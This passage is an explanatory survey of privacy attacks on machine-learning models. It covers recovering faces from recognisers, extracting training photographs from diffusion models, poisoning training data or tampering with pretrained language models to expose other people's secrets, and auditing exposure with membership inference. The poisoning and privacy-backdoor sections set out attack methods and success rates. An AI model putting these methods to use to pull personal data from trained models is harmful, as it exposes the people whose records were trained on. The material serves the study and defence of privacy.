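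Before editing the model, the developer also has to find the leaked detail and the text that preceded it. Someone who asks a company to remove a phone number from a model therefore depends on the company having kept the training data and being able to find the number in it.

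## Recovering one person's face from an image model

A recovered face can match its target in different ways, unlike a recovered phone number, which is either right or wrong. The face may show the same person without resembling any existing photograph, resemble a particular photograph, or be a near copy of one.

People often confuse two experiments that applied different tests. In 2015, researchers used a face-recognition model to construct pictures that strangers could match to the right person, which would show an attacker roughly what that person looks like. In 2023, another team got image generators to return near copies of photographs in the generators' training data, including the clothes and the background.

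### Building a face from a recogniser's confidence

*Model inversion* means using a model's outputs or parameters to infer features of the people or classes in its training data. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart applied it to face recognition in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015). They had ten black-and-white photographs of each of 40 people and trained their models on seven per person. Given any picture, a trained model returns a confidence value for each of the 40 people. The attacker knows one person's name but has no photograph of that person.

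The attack starts from a blank picture and looks for a picture x that minimises

c(x) = 1 − f_k(x)

where f_k(x) is the model's confidence that x shows person k. Each step changes all of the roughly 10,300 pixel values a little, in the direction that lowers c fastest:

x_i = x_{i−1} − λ∇c(x_{i−1})

The researchers set λ to 0.1 and allowed up to 5,000 steps. The search resembles Carlini and Wagner's, except that there is no original photograph to stay close to.

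The simplest of the three models shows why the result is a likeness and not a training photograph. It scores each person by multiplying the pixel values by that person's weights, w_k, and adding up the results. For such a model,

∇f_k = f_k (w_k − Σ_j f_j w_j)

so each step adds person k's weights to the picture and subtracts an average of everyone's. The weights are themselves a blend, because training in effect adds in person k's seven photographs and subtracts other people's. The finished picture therefore contains whatever distinguishes this person from the other 39 across several poses and expressions, and it need not match any one of the seven. If the training data held only one photograph of the person, the likeness could come closer to that photograph.

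Fredrikson and colleagues ran the attack for all 40 names and asked paid workers to match each constructed face to one of five photographs, or to answer that the person was not among them. With the simplest model, workers were right 75% of the time overall, and when the person was among the five, they picked the right photograph up to 87% of the time. Guessing would have been right about 17% of the time. The paper also reports close to 95% for "skilled" workers, but it defines skill partly by accuracy on the task, which makes the high figure less surprising.

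A reconstruction counts as successful here if it shows the same person as the target's photograph. That photograph was held back from training, so workers could not have been recognising a copied picture. The line-up is a lenient test, since hair or glasses may be enough to tell one person from four others. The two more complex models recognised faces more accurately but gave blurrier reconstructions, which workers matched less often.

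A face recogniser has to learn something about every person it can name, so it always holds some information about the target, whereas a language model may never have stored the phone number an attacker wants.

Without white-box access, the attacker must estimate the gradient from the confidence values, which takes about 20,000 queries per step. Fredrikson and colleagues calculated that this would take 50 to 80 days per face with the two complex models, but only about a minute with the simplest. When they rounded the confidence values to the nearest 0.05, the attack no longer produced a recognisable face, but they did not test whether an attacker could adapt to the rounding. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) describes later attacks that need only the reported label.

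### How much of the face comes from the generator

Modern recognisers are deep networks, and an unrestricted search can find pictures that such a network labels with high confidence but that look like nothing to a person. Since 2020, most attackers have therefore restricted the search to realistic faces. They train a generator G on public photographs, which turns a list of numbers w into a face, and then look for

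w* = argmin_w [ −log P(y | G(w)) + λL(w) ]

Here P(y | G(w)) is the recogniser's confidence that the generated face belongs to the target y, and L(w) is a penalty for unlikely faces. The result looks like a photograph of somebody even when the attack has failed, so an attacker who has never seen the target can't easily tell whether it worked.

Researchers usually count these attacks as successful if a second classifier, trained on the same people, identifies the constructed face as the target. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, checked this measure in 27 set-ups. They showed Gemini 2.0, a Google model that accepts images as input, each constructed picture next to four real photographs of the target and asked whether they all showed the same person. The table gives five of the results on faces.

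| Attack | Generator's training pictures | Second classifier names the target | Gemini judges it the same person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | Face photographs | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IF-GMI | Face photographs | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IF-GMI | Portraits from art | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLG-MI | Face photographs | 88.7% | 48.5% |
| PLG-MI | Photographs from the same collection as the target's | 98.7% | 73.7% |

The first three rows are for FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs, and the last two are for CelebA, another such collection. No attack reached 80% on the same-person test in any of the 27 set-ups.

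Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to transfer. An attack can find a face that the recogniser mistakes for the target, and a second classifier trained on the same people for the same task tends to make the same mistake. They tested this on PPA-generated faces that did not show the right person. The second classifier still identified 89% of them as the target, compared with 0.9% of ordinary photographs of strangers.

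The results depend heavily on the generator. Training it on art portraits instead of face photographs cut IF-GMI's success against the same recogniser from 34.5% to 1.6%. But a generator that produced only generic faces could not have reached 34.5%, because Gemini accepted just 4.4% of real photographs of the wrong person. The newer methods seem to recover identity in a minority of cases on FaceScrub, if the generator can already produce a similar face.

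Even the same-person figures may be too high. Ho and colleagues had four people judge each of 300 constructed pictures and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95% of the faces that people accepted, but also 23% of those they rejected. If the same error rates applied to PPA, its 28.4% would correspond to a true rate of about 8%. But the rate of wrongly accepted faces evidently varies between attacks, because Gemini accepted fewer than 2% of all the faces from the art-portrait generator.

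### An argument that the usual scores are too low

In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) make nearly the opposite complaint, that many defences look good only because researchers test them with a fixed attack whose search gets stuck. They changed the loss and made the search's steps ten times larger, but left the generator and the recogniser unchanged. They also rescored the standard attack's pictures with a second, adversarially trained classifier, which should therefore rely more on features people can see. These are the results for four recognisers trained on FaceScrub.

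| Recogniser | Standard attack, usual classifier | Adapted attack, usual classifier | Standard attack, adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% | 46.3% |
| NegLS defence | 10.5% | 69.2% | 6.9% |
| Trap-MID defence | 40.1% | 87.3% | 23.2% |
| Adversarial training (stronger version) | 43.0% | 63.2% | 90.1% |

NegLS changes the labels used in training, which weakens the gradients that the standard attack follows. It seemed to reduce the attack's success to about a tenth, but most of that protection disappeared once the attacker changed the search. Carlini and Wagner had shown that defensive distillation was weak in a similar way.

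The two criticisms are compatible. Smith and colleagues show that attackers can search better, and Ho and colleagues show that many of the faces attackers find are not the target's. Smith and colleagues scored their pictures with classifiers rather than people, so we can't tell from the rise from 10.5% to 69.2% how many more faces a person would recognise. On the same-person test, NegLS had cut the standard attack's success from 28.7% to 10.5% on a somewhat different recogniser. Neither group ran that test on faces from the adapted attack.

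The last row of the table is a problem for developers who use adversarial training to resist altered images, because Smith and colleagues found that the better a recogniser resists such images, the more recognisable the faces it leaks tend to be. A formula based on accuracy on ordinary and altered images, fitted to a few kinds of model, predicted the leakage of the others fairly well. Recognisers that resist altered images probably leak more because they depend on visible features, so their gradients trace the eyes, nose and mouth, which an attacker needs. The 90.1% may be inflated, since a recogniser and a scoring classifier that were both adversarially trained could share mistakes in the way Ho and colleagues describe.

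*Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025) extends inversion to LLaVA, an open chatbot model that accepts images, and reconstructs celebrities' faces from it. The paper shows four of these faces beside training photographs. The faces resemble the photographs, but these examples don't establish how often the attack works.

An attacker who has stolen a person's face template, the list of numbers that a recognition system computes from a photograph, can recover the face more easily than one who has only a name. According to *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026), faces rebuilt from the templates of two dedicated recognition systems passed an identity check 67% to 100% of the time, depending on the method. Faces rebuilt from the output of general-purpose image encoders passed far less often.

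### Getting a diffusion model to return a photograph

Most modern image generators are diffusion models. During training, the software takes a picture x and mixes in random noise ε:

x′ = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The number a_t falls from 1 to 0 as t rises, so x′ ranges from the clean picture to pure noise. The network learns to predict the noise in x′, usually with the picture's caption as a guide. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and has the network remove it a little at a time. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, even with the same caption.

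Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, looked for captions where this variety disappears. They attacked Stable Diffusion, an open model with 890 million parameters, trained on 160 million images. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) had already found that the training images Stable Diffusion replicated tended to have more duplicates than usual. Carlini and colleagues therefore compared the features of all the training images to find near duplicates, and selected the 350,000 most duplicated. They generated 500 pictures from each one's caption, 175 million in total.

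They flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 pictures were nearly identical to one another. To stop plain backgrounds from making unrelated pictures look alike, they cut each picture into 16 tiles and compared pictures by their least similar pair of tiles. They then checked the flagged pictures against the training data using the distance

ℓ₂(a, b) = √( Σ_i (a_i − b_i)² / d )

where d is the number of pixel values, each between 0 and 1. A distance of 0.15 or less counted as a copy. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

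This test found 94 copies, and inspection by eye raised the total to 109. An output counts only if it reproduces a particular training image, so showing the same person is not enough. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced an unmistakable likeness, but this did not count because the nearest training images were more than 0.3 away. Someone whose appearance a model has learned this well may reasonably object even though no photograph has leaked.

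An attacker can also use repetition to recognise a copy without the training data, which attackers in most of the earlier cases did not have. Carlini and colleagues ranked captions by how closely the pictures generated from each one matched each other, and could pick out 50 memorised images with no false positives.

### The odds for someone pictured once

The 94 copies came from the 350,000 most promising captions in the training data, or about one copy per 3,700 captions. Most of the copied images had at least 100 near duplicates in that data. The main subject was a recognisable person in 58% of the copied images, or roughly 55 to 65 pictures. An attacker who wants a chosen person depends on that person's photograph being among them.

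An image model is most likely to reproduce a person's face if the person is famous and has one much-copied portrait. In one case, a public figure's name alone made the model return a near copy of her Wikipedia picture. Carlini and colleagues generally assumed that the attacker knew the training caption.

Another test checked whether Stable Diffusion would also return pictures that had no duplicates in its training data. It used the 10,000 images that differed most from the rest of the data, which were expected to be the most exposed, and recovered none of them. This result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, and the rate for an ordinary photograph that appears once is probably lower. The method would miss a copy that appeared in fewer than 10 of the 500 generated pictures, but an attacker without the original would also have trouble telling such a copy from an invented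 face.

Photographs that appear only once in the training data can sometimes be recovered too. The researchers tried to extract the 500 most unusual images from Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and recovered three, each of which appeared only once. They also recovered 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images. Imagen is larger than Stable Diffusion, and Google trained it for longer on fewer images, all of which may increase memorisation. The 2.3% rate on duplicated images overstates the difference between the models, because those 1,000 images were a more extreme selection than the 350,000 tested on Stable Diffusion.

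Small training sets carry more risk. Carlini and colleagues trained 16 small models on halves of CIFAR-10, generated about a million images, and compared every output with the training data. This untargeted search recovered 1,280 training images, about 2.5% of the dataset. A hospital's generator trained on a few thousand scans could be closer to these models than to Stable Diffusion.

### Copies and templates in newer work

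Later researchers distinguish *verbatim* memorisation, where the model returns a whole training picture, from *template* memorisation, where it repeats the layout but changes details. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) uses 500 memorised examples of both kinds that Webster collected in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023). The 2026 paper describes verbatim copies as much rarer in newer models whose developers removed duplicates before training, and for Stable Diffusion 2.0 it studies only templates. A template is of little use to someone looking for a face if the face is one of the details that change.

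*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026) describes a way to retrieve memorised pictures without a caption. The researchers add noise to a picture until little of it remains, have the model remove the noise, and repeat this thousands of times. The picture keeps changing until it reaches one that the model rebuilds almost every time. In one run of 10,000 cycles on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it settled on a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 cycles, and later on a room with a white couch. Both are stock scenes that online shops use to display different artworks, and the artwork on the wall kept changing while the room stayed the same.

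The attacker needs no knowledge of the training data to use this method, but cannot control which picture appears. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes another attack on models without captions, in which a classifier trained on generated pictures guides the search.

According to *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025), there is still no complete explanation of how a caption leads a model to reproduce the picture it was paired with in training. The two 2026 studies of copying ran their experiments on 2022 versions of Stable Diffusion, so their results cannot show whether the commercial image generators of 2026 still reproduce training pictures, or how often those copies would include a chosen person's photograph.

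## Planting text in training data to expose someone else's secret

An attacker who wants someone's phone number or photograph may be able to influence what a model memorises by adding examples to the data before training. This is a form of poisoning attack, but the goal is to learn about another contributor's record instead of changing the model's answer. The attacker cannot see or alter that contributor's data.

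In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) studied this attack when the attacker has limited access. The attacker adds examples to the training data once, takes no further part in training, and can then only query the finished model, but knows what kind of data the developer uses and how the training works.

### How a false copy exposes a true one

An attacker who uses membership inference to check whether a victim's photograph is in the training data needs the model's output to depend on the victim's copy. Planting more correctly labelled copies would not help, because the model would then label the photograph correctly whether or not the victim had contributed it.

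Tramèr and colleagues first show this on a classifier that labels a photograph by a majority vote among the five most similar training photographs. The attacker plants five copies of the victim's photograph: two with the right label, two with a wrong label, and a very slightly altered one, also with the wrong label. If the original is absent from the training data, the classifier gives it the wrong label by three votes to two. If it is present, it takes the place of the altered copy, and the right label wins three to two. As long as no other training photograph is that similar, the label reveals with certainty whether the original was there.

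For a neural network, the attacker plants several copies of the victim's example with the same wrong label. The network learns that label, which makes the victim's correctly labelled copy an outlier, and training on an outlier changes a network's output much more than training on a typical example. In one case, networks trained without planted copies were at least 99.98% confident that a photograph showed a ship, whether or not the photograph was in their training data. With 16 mislabelled copies, their confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% if the correctly labelled copy was present and at most 2.4% if it was absent. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore revealed that the correctly labelled copy was in the training data.

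The researchers tested 250 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 photographs. When set to wrongly flag only one in 1,000 photographs absent from the training data, the attack detected 7% of those present. Adding eight mislabelled copies of each photograph raised this to 59%. Poisoning helped most with the photographs that were hardest to detect without it, so having a record that looks like everybody else's does not protect someone from an attacker who targets them. For the hardest 5%, four mislabelled copies of each raised the detection rate from 0.1% to 43%.

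The same method can reveal a missing detail about a person. In a test on census records, the attacker knew everything about a person except one feature, such as gender, and planted mislabelled copies of both possible versions of the record. At the same false-alarm rate, 16 copies raised the detection rate for women from 1% to 30%. Without poisoning, the attack did worse than a program that guessed gender from the person's other details.

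Tramèr and colleagues also tested an untargeted attack, which needed far more poison. The attacker supplied half of the training data, but the detection rate rose only from 9% to 16%. The rule that an untargeted goal is never harder still holds, because "untargeted" in that rule means exposing *any* record, while this attack tried to expose *every* record.

### Recovering a six-digit number

To test whether poisoning could expose a secret the attacker did not know, the researchers trained small versions of GPT-2 on about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They inserted a random six-digit number after a 125-token passage. The attacker, who knew the passage, ranked all one million possible numbers by the probability the model assigned to each.

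Without poisoning, the number's average exposure was 3.1 bits, because any language model gives some numbers, such as 123456, a high probability. An attacker can correct for this with *shadow models*, which are similar models trained without the secret. Comparing the target's probabilities with the shadow models' raised the exposure to 7.4 bits.

Text has no labels to falsify, so the attacker planted the known passage 64 times with a false ending. The poisoned model assigned so much probability to the false ending that every six-digit number became very unlikely, and the true number's single appearance in the training data then made a larger relative difference to its probability. Exposure rose to 9.2 bits, so the attacker needed about 3.5 times fewer guesses than with shadow models alone.

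The paper's best-known result is a larger improvement, from a median of 9,018 guesses to 230, but it required the attacker to also choose the text that came before the secret. An attacker could do this by designing a form that other people fill in, or by sending the victim a message just before they write down the secret, if the developer joins the two texts. Secrets were more exposed when they followed text that was hard for the model to predict, such as computer code. An attacker who can't choose the preceding text should expect something closer to the 3.5-fold improvement.

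Poisoning can also replace shadow models, which take a lot of compute to train. Poisoning alone raised exposure from 3.1 to 7.3 bits, about as much as the shadow models did. But it helped only if the attacker knew at least the last eight tokens before the secret.

### Neural phishing

A ranking of a million numbers helps only an attacker who can test many guesses. In *Teach LLMs to Phish*, Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) tried to make the model write out the whole secret. The attacker first plants short, ordinary-looking texts in the training data, in which invented digits follow a description of a person or situation. A company later fine-tunes the model on internal documents, one of which contains a personal number. Training on the planted texts makes the model more likely to memorise digits in a similar position, including those of the real number.

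The main tests used Pythia 2.8B, the Enron emails and a random 12-digit number that appeared twice. Panda and colleagues trained at least 100 models for each setting and counted a success only when they recovered all 12 digits. Without planted texts, they never recovered the number.

| What the attacker knew about the text before the secret | Planted texts | Secrets recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
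| Nothing | 50 | 10% |
| Nothing, but the planted texts mark their digits as false | Up to 100 | 15% |
| It is a short biography | Up to 100 | 40% |
| Its exact words | 25 | About 67% |

For the third row, the attacker planted biographies of Alexander Hamilton, the American statesman, to expose an unrelated person's number. Marking the planted digits as false helped because a model trained on the same digits too often memorised them instead of the real number.

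Even failed attempts could help an attacker. The model often got the first six to nine digits right and then repeated them. An attacker who knew that the first nine were right would have only 1,000 numbers left to try.

When Panda and colleagues prompted the model with a changed name, age, employer and city, it produced the secret more often, at rates of up to about 80%. In Nazare and colleagues' experiments on contact details, however, rewording the prompt usually removed most of the leakage. Panda and colleagues suggest that the poisoned model links the secret to many similar prompts, whereas an ordinary model memorises one exact sequence. This helps an attacker who knows little about the victim. But if a prompt with the wrong name produces the same digits, an attacker who wants a particular person's number can't tell from the digits alone whose they are. In a test with 10 secrets, the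 attack could recover about five, but each secret followed a differently worded passage. Ten employees' records in one standard layout would better test whether the model matches each secret to the right person.

Recovery rates rose as model size increased from 1.4 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. They also often more than doubled when the secret appeared twice in the training data instead of once. For 21-digit secrets, the rate rose from at most 1% to nearly 20%.

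The model also has to train on the planted texts before it trains on the secret. An attacker who knew the exact words leading up to the secret could plant texts during pretraining and still succeed about 30% of the time after 10,000 more training steps on clean text. If the texts came at the end of pretraining, the rate was almost 10%. For an attacker who knew nothing about the secret, the effect faded much sooner.

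The model also forgets the secret as training continues. In most of the tests, the attacker could query the model immediately after it was trained on the secret. With 100 varied prompts and a majority vote, the attack still worked well after 400 more steps, but it never worked after 1,000. At 64 examples per step, 1,000 steps is about 64,000 examples. A company that fine-tunes on fewer texts than that could release a model that still holds the secret. In the test with 10 secrets, the attacker could still recover at least one of them over 20% of the time after 4,000 steps, but none after 10,000.

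### Tampering with the model before fine-tuning

Some attacks require adding text to a company's private documents, which few outsiders can do. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) raises this objection, since developers usually fine-tune on carefully selected data. But many developers start from a pretrained model downloaded from a public site, where an attacker can publish an altered model and wait for a victim to fine-tune it.

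*Forget to Flourish* (Rashid, Liu and colleagues, 2025), first presented at a 2024 workshop, reverses a familiar way to reduce memorisation, which is to train a model on slightly altered copies of each example. The attacker, who knows the beginning of each target text, adds a random ending and trains the pretrained model to give the result a *lower* probability. When the victim later fine-tunes the model, it fits the true endings more closely than it would have without the tampering. To keep the model useful and the tampering hard to notice, the attacker caps the model's loss on 500 ordinary Wikipedia texts.

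Rashid and colleagues report that this improved both extraction and membership inference in almost every set-up they tried, with models of 1.3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The attacker still needs the beginning of the victim's text, which in the standard test was about the first fifth.

In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) claim that they could reconstruct individual fine-tuning examples with "guaranteed success" by altering a pretrained model's parameters. This removes much of the uncertainty that limits other extraction attacks.

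A different paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), concerns membership inference. As the 2026 survey explains, the attacker makes a language model memorise the target records before the victim downloads it. Fine-tuning reinforces the model's memorisation of target records that are also in the victim's data, while the model partly forgets the others, so their loss rises. The attacker can then use the loss to tell which target records were in the victim's data.

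Some developers merge several models by combining their parameters instead of fine-tuning one, which gives attackers another way to expose private data. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025) describes a model that an attacker has trained to reveal private details in response to certain instructions. If a victim merges it with a model trained on private data, the merged model may reveal that data.

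### Decoys around the secret

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who plants decoys that have the same form as the victim's record but contain random numbers. The attacker tries to raise the model's loss on the decoys, while ordinary training lowers its loss on the true record. This leaves the true record as the one probable answer among many improbable ones.

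An attacker who controls the training program can penalise the model for giving the decoys a high probability. In tests on nine language models with 100 invented secrets, this made each model give at least 99 of the secrets a probability above 50%. Without the attack, each model did so for at most one secret.

An attacker who can only contribute data has to get the same effect from ordinary training. Al Mamun and colleagues adapted the gradient matching that Geiping and colleagues had used on photographs. They add a short sequence of tokens to each decoy, chosen so that training on it changes the parameters as a penalty would. The attacker needs a surrogate model with the same design as the victim's. For one nine-digit number, 100 decoys raised the probability of the true answer from 0.003 to 0.44. Fifty decoys raised it only to 0.09, and 500 or more worked less well than 100.

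This version's highest success rate on language models is 86% in the paper's summary but 100% in its results, perhaps because the paper uses more than one threshold. Both figures count a secret as a success if the model gives it a high enough probability after the true preceding text. At the lower threshold of 10%, an attacker who sampled 10 answers would have at least a 65% chance of seeing the secret. The models went through the data 20 times, so they trained on each secret far more often than the models in Panda and colleagues' experiments. Repetition alone does not explain the result, because without poisoning at most 15% of the secrets passed the 10% threshold.

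The strongest version of the attack is realistic in *federated learning*, where several organisations train a shared model by exchanging parameter changes instead of data. Each participant controls its own training, so a malicious one can penalise decoys directly. With one malicious participant among 10, the shared language models assigned a probability above 50% to 83–100% of the other participants' secrets, even though each participant kept its data separate. Tramèr and colleagues make a similar point about cryptographic methods for joint training, which hide each party's data during the calculation but don't stop the finished model from revealing it.

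### What the attacker needs and what the developer can do

The attacker must first get data or a model into the victim's training. Chatbot developers sometimes make this easy by training on conversations that users contribute. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists several sets of these, including the shared chats used to train the open model Vicuna. Developers can screen such contributions, and mislabelled photographs should be fairly easy to find. The token sequences attached to Al Mamun and colleagues' decoys might be too, if they read as nonsense. Neural phishing is harder to screen for because the texts look ordinary, and the attacker can make each one different so that removing duplicates doesn't catch them.

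For downloaded models, *Privacy Backdoors* recommends checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters the file. A checksum exposes a tampered copy of a well-known model but doesn't protect users if the original publisher is the attacker.

The victim's secret must also be in the training data. A developer can remove personal numbers before training, though Lukas and colleagues' work on redaction suggests that some will remain. Panda and colleagues point out that deleting every long number would damage the model's arithmetic. They propose planting a dummy number for each kind of secret, so that the model gives the dummy to anyone who asks, but they have not tested this.

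If the secret stays in the data, the developer can limit how much any one example affects training. Tramèr and colleagues did this by capping the loss on each example. With a moderate cap, planting more than one mislabelled copy made their targeted attack less effective, but ordinary membership inference still worked. A much tighter cap reduced membership inference nearly to chance but lowered the classifier's accuracy from 91% to 87%. Differentially private training is a more rigorous version of this defence, although Al Mamun and colleagues claim that an attacker who can query the model's loss can still identify the secret.

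Tramèr and colleagues' attacker needs the finished language model's probabilities for a million candidate numbers. A provider can withhold those probabilities, but neural phishing needs only the text the model generates.

Nearly all of the secrets in these experiments were random digits that the researchers inserted after a clear introductory phrase. A real account number might be easier to extract because it appears in a dozen forwarded emails, or harder because it appears in a layout the attacker did not foresee. The measured rates could therefore be too high or too low for real secrets. Researchers could check this by planting text aimed at the real phone numbers in the Enron emails and comparing the results.

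## Testing and limiting the exposure of one person's record

A hospital that plans to release a model trained on medical records may want to know how much the model would reveal about a particular patient. The hospital can test this more thoroughly than an outsider because it has the records and can retrain the model without that patient's record. Most auditors test for membership inference, which means working out whether a record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, for instance if the data covers only people who were tested for some disease. It is also easier to infer than the record's content. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) explains that anyone who could accurately reconstruct a record could also tell whether it was used in training. A model that resists the strongest membership attacks therefore also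 resists accurate reconstruction.

### Two bell curves for one record

Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so the simplest membership test checks whether the loss on a record is low. Carlini, Chien and colleagues tried this in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on half of the photographs. The test was right about 60% of the time overall. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. Some photographs are so easy to classify that their loss is low even if the classifier didn't train on them.

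Their *likelihood-ratio attack*, known as LiRA, asks instead what loss to expect for this particular record. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record and half without. Each model gives some confidence p to the record's true label. The loss is −log p, but the attack uses the score log(p / (1 − p)), because these scores form roughly a bell curve. The attacker fits one curve to the models trained with the record and another to the models trained without it, then computes

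Λ = N(s; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(s; μ_out, σ_out²)

Here s is the target model's score for the record, and N is the height of a bell curve with the given mean and variance. A large Λ suggests that the record was in the training data.

Suppose that, for one photograph, models trained without it have an average score of 2 and models trained with it have an average score of 5, both with a standard deviation of 1. These averages correspond to confidences of about 88% and 99.3%. The target model's score is 4.5, which is 0.5 below the average with the photograph and 2.5 above the average without it. That score is about 20 times as likely if the model was trained with the photograph. An auditor who had put the chance of membership at 50% should now put it at about 95%, but one who had put it at one in 1,000 should now put it at only about 2%.

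The attacker has to set the threshold at about 5.09 to wrongly flag only one in 1,000 models trained without the photograph. About 46% of the models trained with it score higher, so the attack has a true-positive rate of 46% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The score of 4.5 is below this threshold, despite the ratio of 20. A single threshold on the loss works badly because models trained without an easier photograph might already average 6, and a score of 5.09 would suggest that the photograph was absent.

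Carlini and colleagues report the true-positive rate at very low false-positive rates because overall accuracy can hide a serious breach. They describe one attack that is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for everyone else, and another that is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first exposes anybody. The table gives LiRA's results with 256 shadow models on two sets of photographs and one of Wikipedia text.

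| Data | Members found at 0.001% false positives | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.2% | 8.4% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.2% | 27.6% | 82.6% |
| WikiText-103 | 0.09% | 1.4% | 65.6% |

On CIFAR-10, none of the re-tested earlier attacks found more than 2.2% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attack that found 2.2% was 53.5% accurate overall, while the simple loss test was 59.4% accurate and found none.

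An attacker can also train all the shadow models before knowing which record to test, then fit only the curve for models trained without that record. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this lowered the true-positive rate by at most a fifth.

Developers may be able to get a rough warning without shadow models. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's success is closely related to the ratio between a model's loss on new data and its loss on training data. But the ratio is a single number for the whole model, so it can't identify the people whose records are most exposed.

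### Language models of up to a billion parameters

Training hundreds of shadow models takes little compute when the data are small photographs, but a great deal for language models. Earlier researchers had therefore mostly used weaker attacks on language models, and these often did no better than guessing. Some had reported much better results, but they compared training texts with texts published after the model's training ended, so an attack could succeed by recognising newer text.

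In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, and used 128 shadow models for each attack. They mainly report the AUC, the probability that the attack scores a random training text higher than a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

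Models trained once on a typical amount of text for their size had AUCs from 0.547 to 0.699. A model with 85 million parameters had the highest AUC, while the one with about a billion had only 0.553. When every model trained on the same amount of text, however, larger models were consistently more exposed. Training on the same text more than once also increased exposure. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after training once on its full dataset, and 0.744 after training twice on half of it.

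LiRA's designers had warned against averages such as the AUC, so Hayes and colleagues also examined individual texts. Longer texts and those that came late in training tended to be more exposed. For many texts, LiRA's result was close to a coin toss and could change with the random order of the training data. An audit that finds no exposure of one person's record may therefore give a different result after the developer retrains the model on the same data.

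They then tested whether the most exposed texts were also the easiest to extract. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in the training data of a model with 140 million parameters, 713 were in it, compared with about 500 expected by chance. Given the first 50 tokens of each text, the model was very unlikely to produce the next 50. Even for the easiest of those 713 to extract, the chance was about one in 100,000 per sample, so an attacker would need about 230,000 samples for a 90% chance of success.

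The two risks can differ this much because membership inference depends on how much training changed the model's output, while extraction depends on how probable the text is after training. If training raised a passage's probability from one in 10⁴⁰ to one in 10³⁰, LiRA might detect the change easily, but nobody would ever see the model generate the passage. An auditor worried about extraction has to measure it directly, for example by calculating the chance that repeated sampling would produce the text. The experiment used a small model trained once on its data, and larger models memorise more, so the most exposed texts in a large model could also be extractable.

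### The most exposed records

A true-positive rate of 8% could mean that every record has an 8% chance of detection, or that 8% of records are almost certain to be detected and the rest are safe. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) measured the rate for each CIFAR-10 photograph, using 20,000 models trained on random halves of the data. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA detected about 4% of members across the dataset but detected the most exposed photograph 99.9% of the time. The photographs most at risk had a wrong label, an ambiguous subject or an unusual scene, such as a boat on land.

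Average leakage across many records can hide the exposure of one person. For example, a program might report whether one fixed person's record is in the data and reveal nothing else. If a researcher tests it on enough records, its average leakage is close to zero, although it gives that person no privacy.

Few developers can train 20,000 models to audit a defence. Aerni and colleagues instead insert 500 canaries, chosen to be about as exposed as the most exposed real record, and train 64 models. An auditor who picked the 500 most exposed real photographs would get a rate of 63%, well below 99.9%, because exposure drops quickly after the first few. Randomly mislabelled photographs came much closer to 99.9%.

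Aerni and colleagues used this method on five defences that had looked fairly private on average. The measured leakage rose by a factor of two to more than 50, and the ranking of the defences changed. One of them, DFKD, trains the final classifier only on synthetic pictures. It was among the best defences on the average test, but the attack detected 72% of its mislabelled canaries.

Another defence, SELENA, trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains the final model on each photograph using predictions only from models that had not trained on it. This protects a photograph on its own, and the attack detected only 13.8% of mislabelled canaries. But if the data also contains a near copy of the photograph, models trained on the mislabelled one can pass on the false label when they predict a label for the copy. With such copies present half of the time, the detection rate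 rose to 52.7%.

HAMP, a third defence, scrambles the classifier's confidence values but preserves the order of the labels. The standard attack detected 2.1% of ordinary members, but an attack that used only the reported labels detected almost three times as many. As with defensive distillation and NegLS, part of the apparent protection came from testing with an attack that did not suit the defence.

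All of these tests used CIFAR-10, and mislabelled canaries are more exposed than a typical record. But an average can understate the risk to someone with a rare disease or an unusual name, whose record may be one of the outliers.

### An attacker who knows every other record

A developer can't know what an attacker already has, so Balle and colleagues consider an extreme case, in which the attacker knows the whole training set except for one record. If a company publishes the average salary of 10 employees, anyone who knows nine of the salaries can work out the tenth. Something similar is true of simple models such as linear regression. At the end of training, the gradients of the loss on all the records add up to zero, so the unknown record z must satisfy

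∇L(z; θ) = −Σ ∇L(z′; θ)

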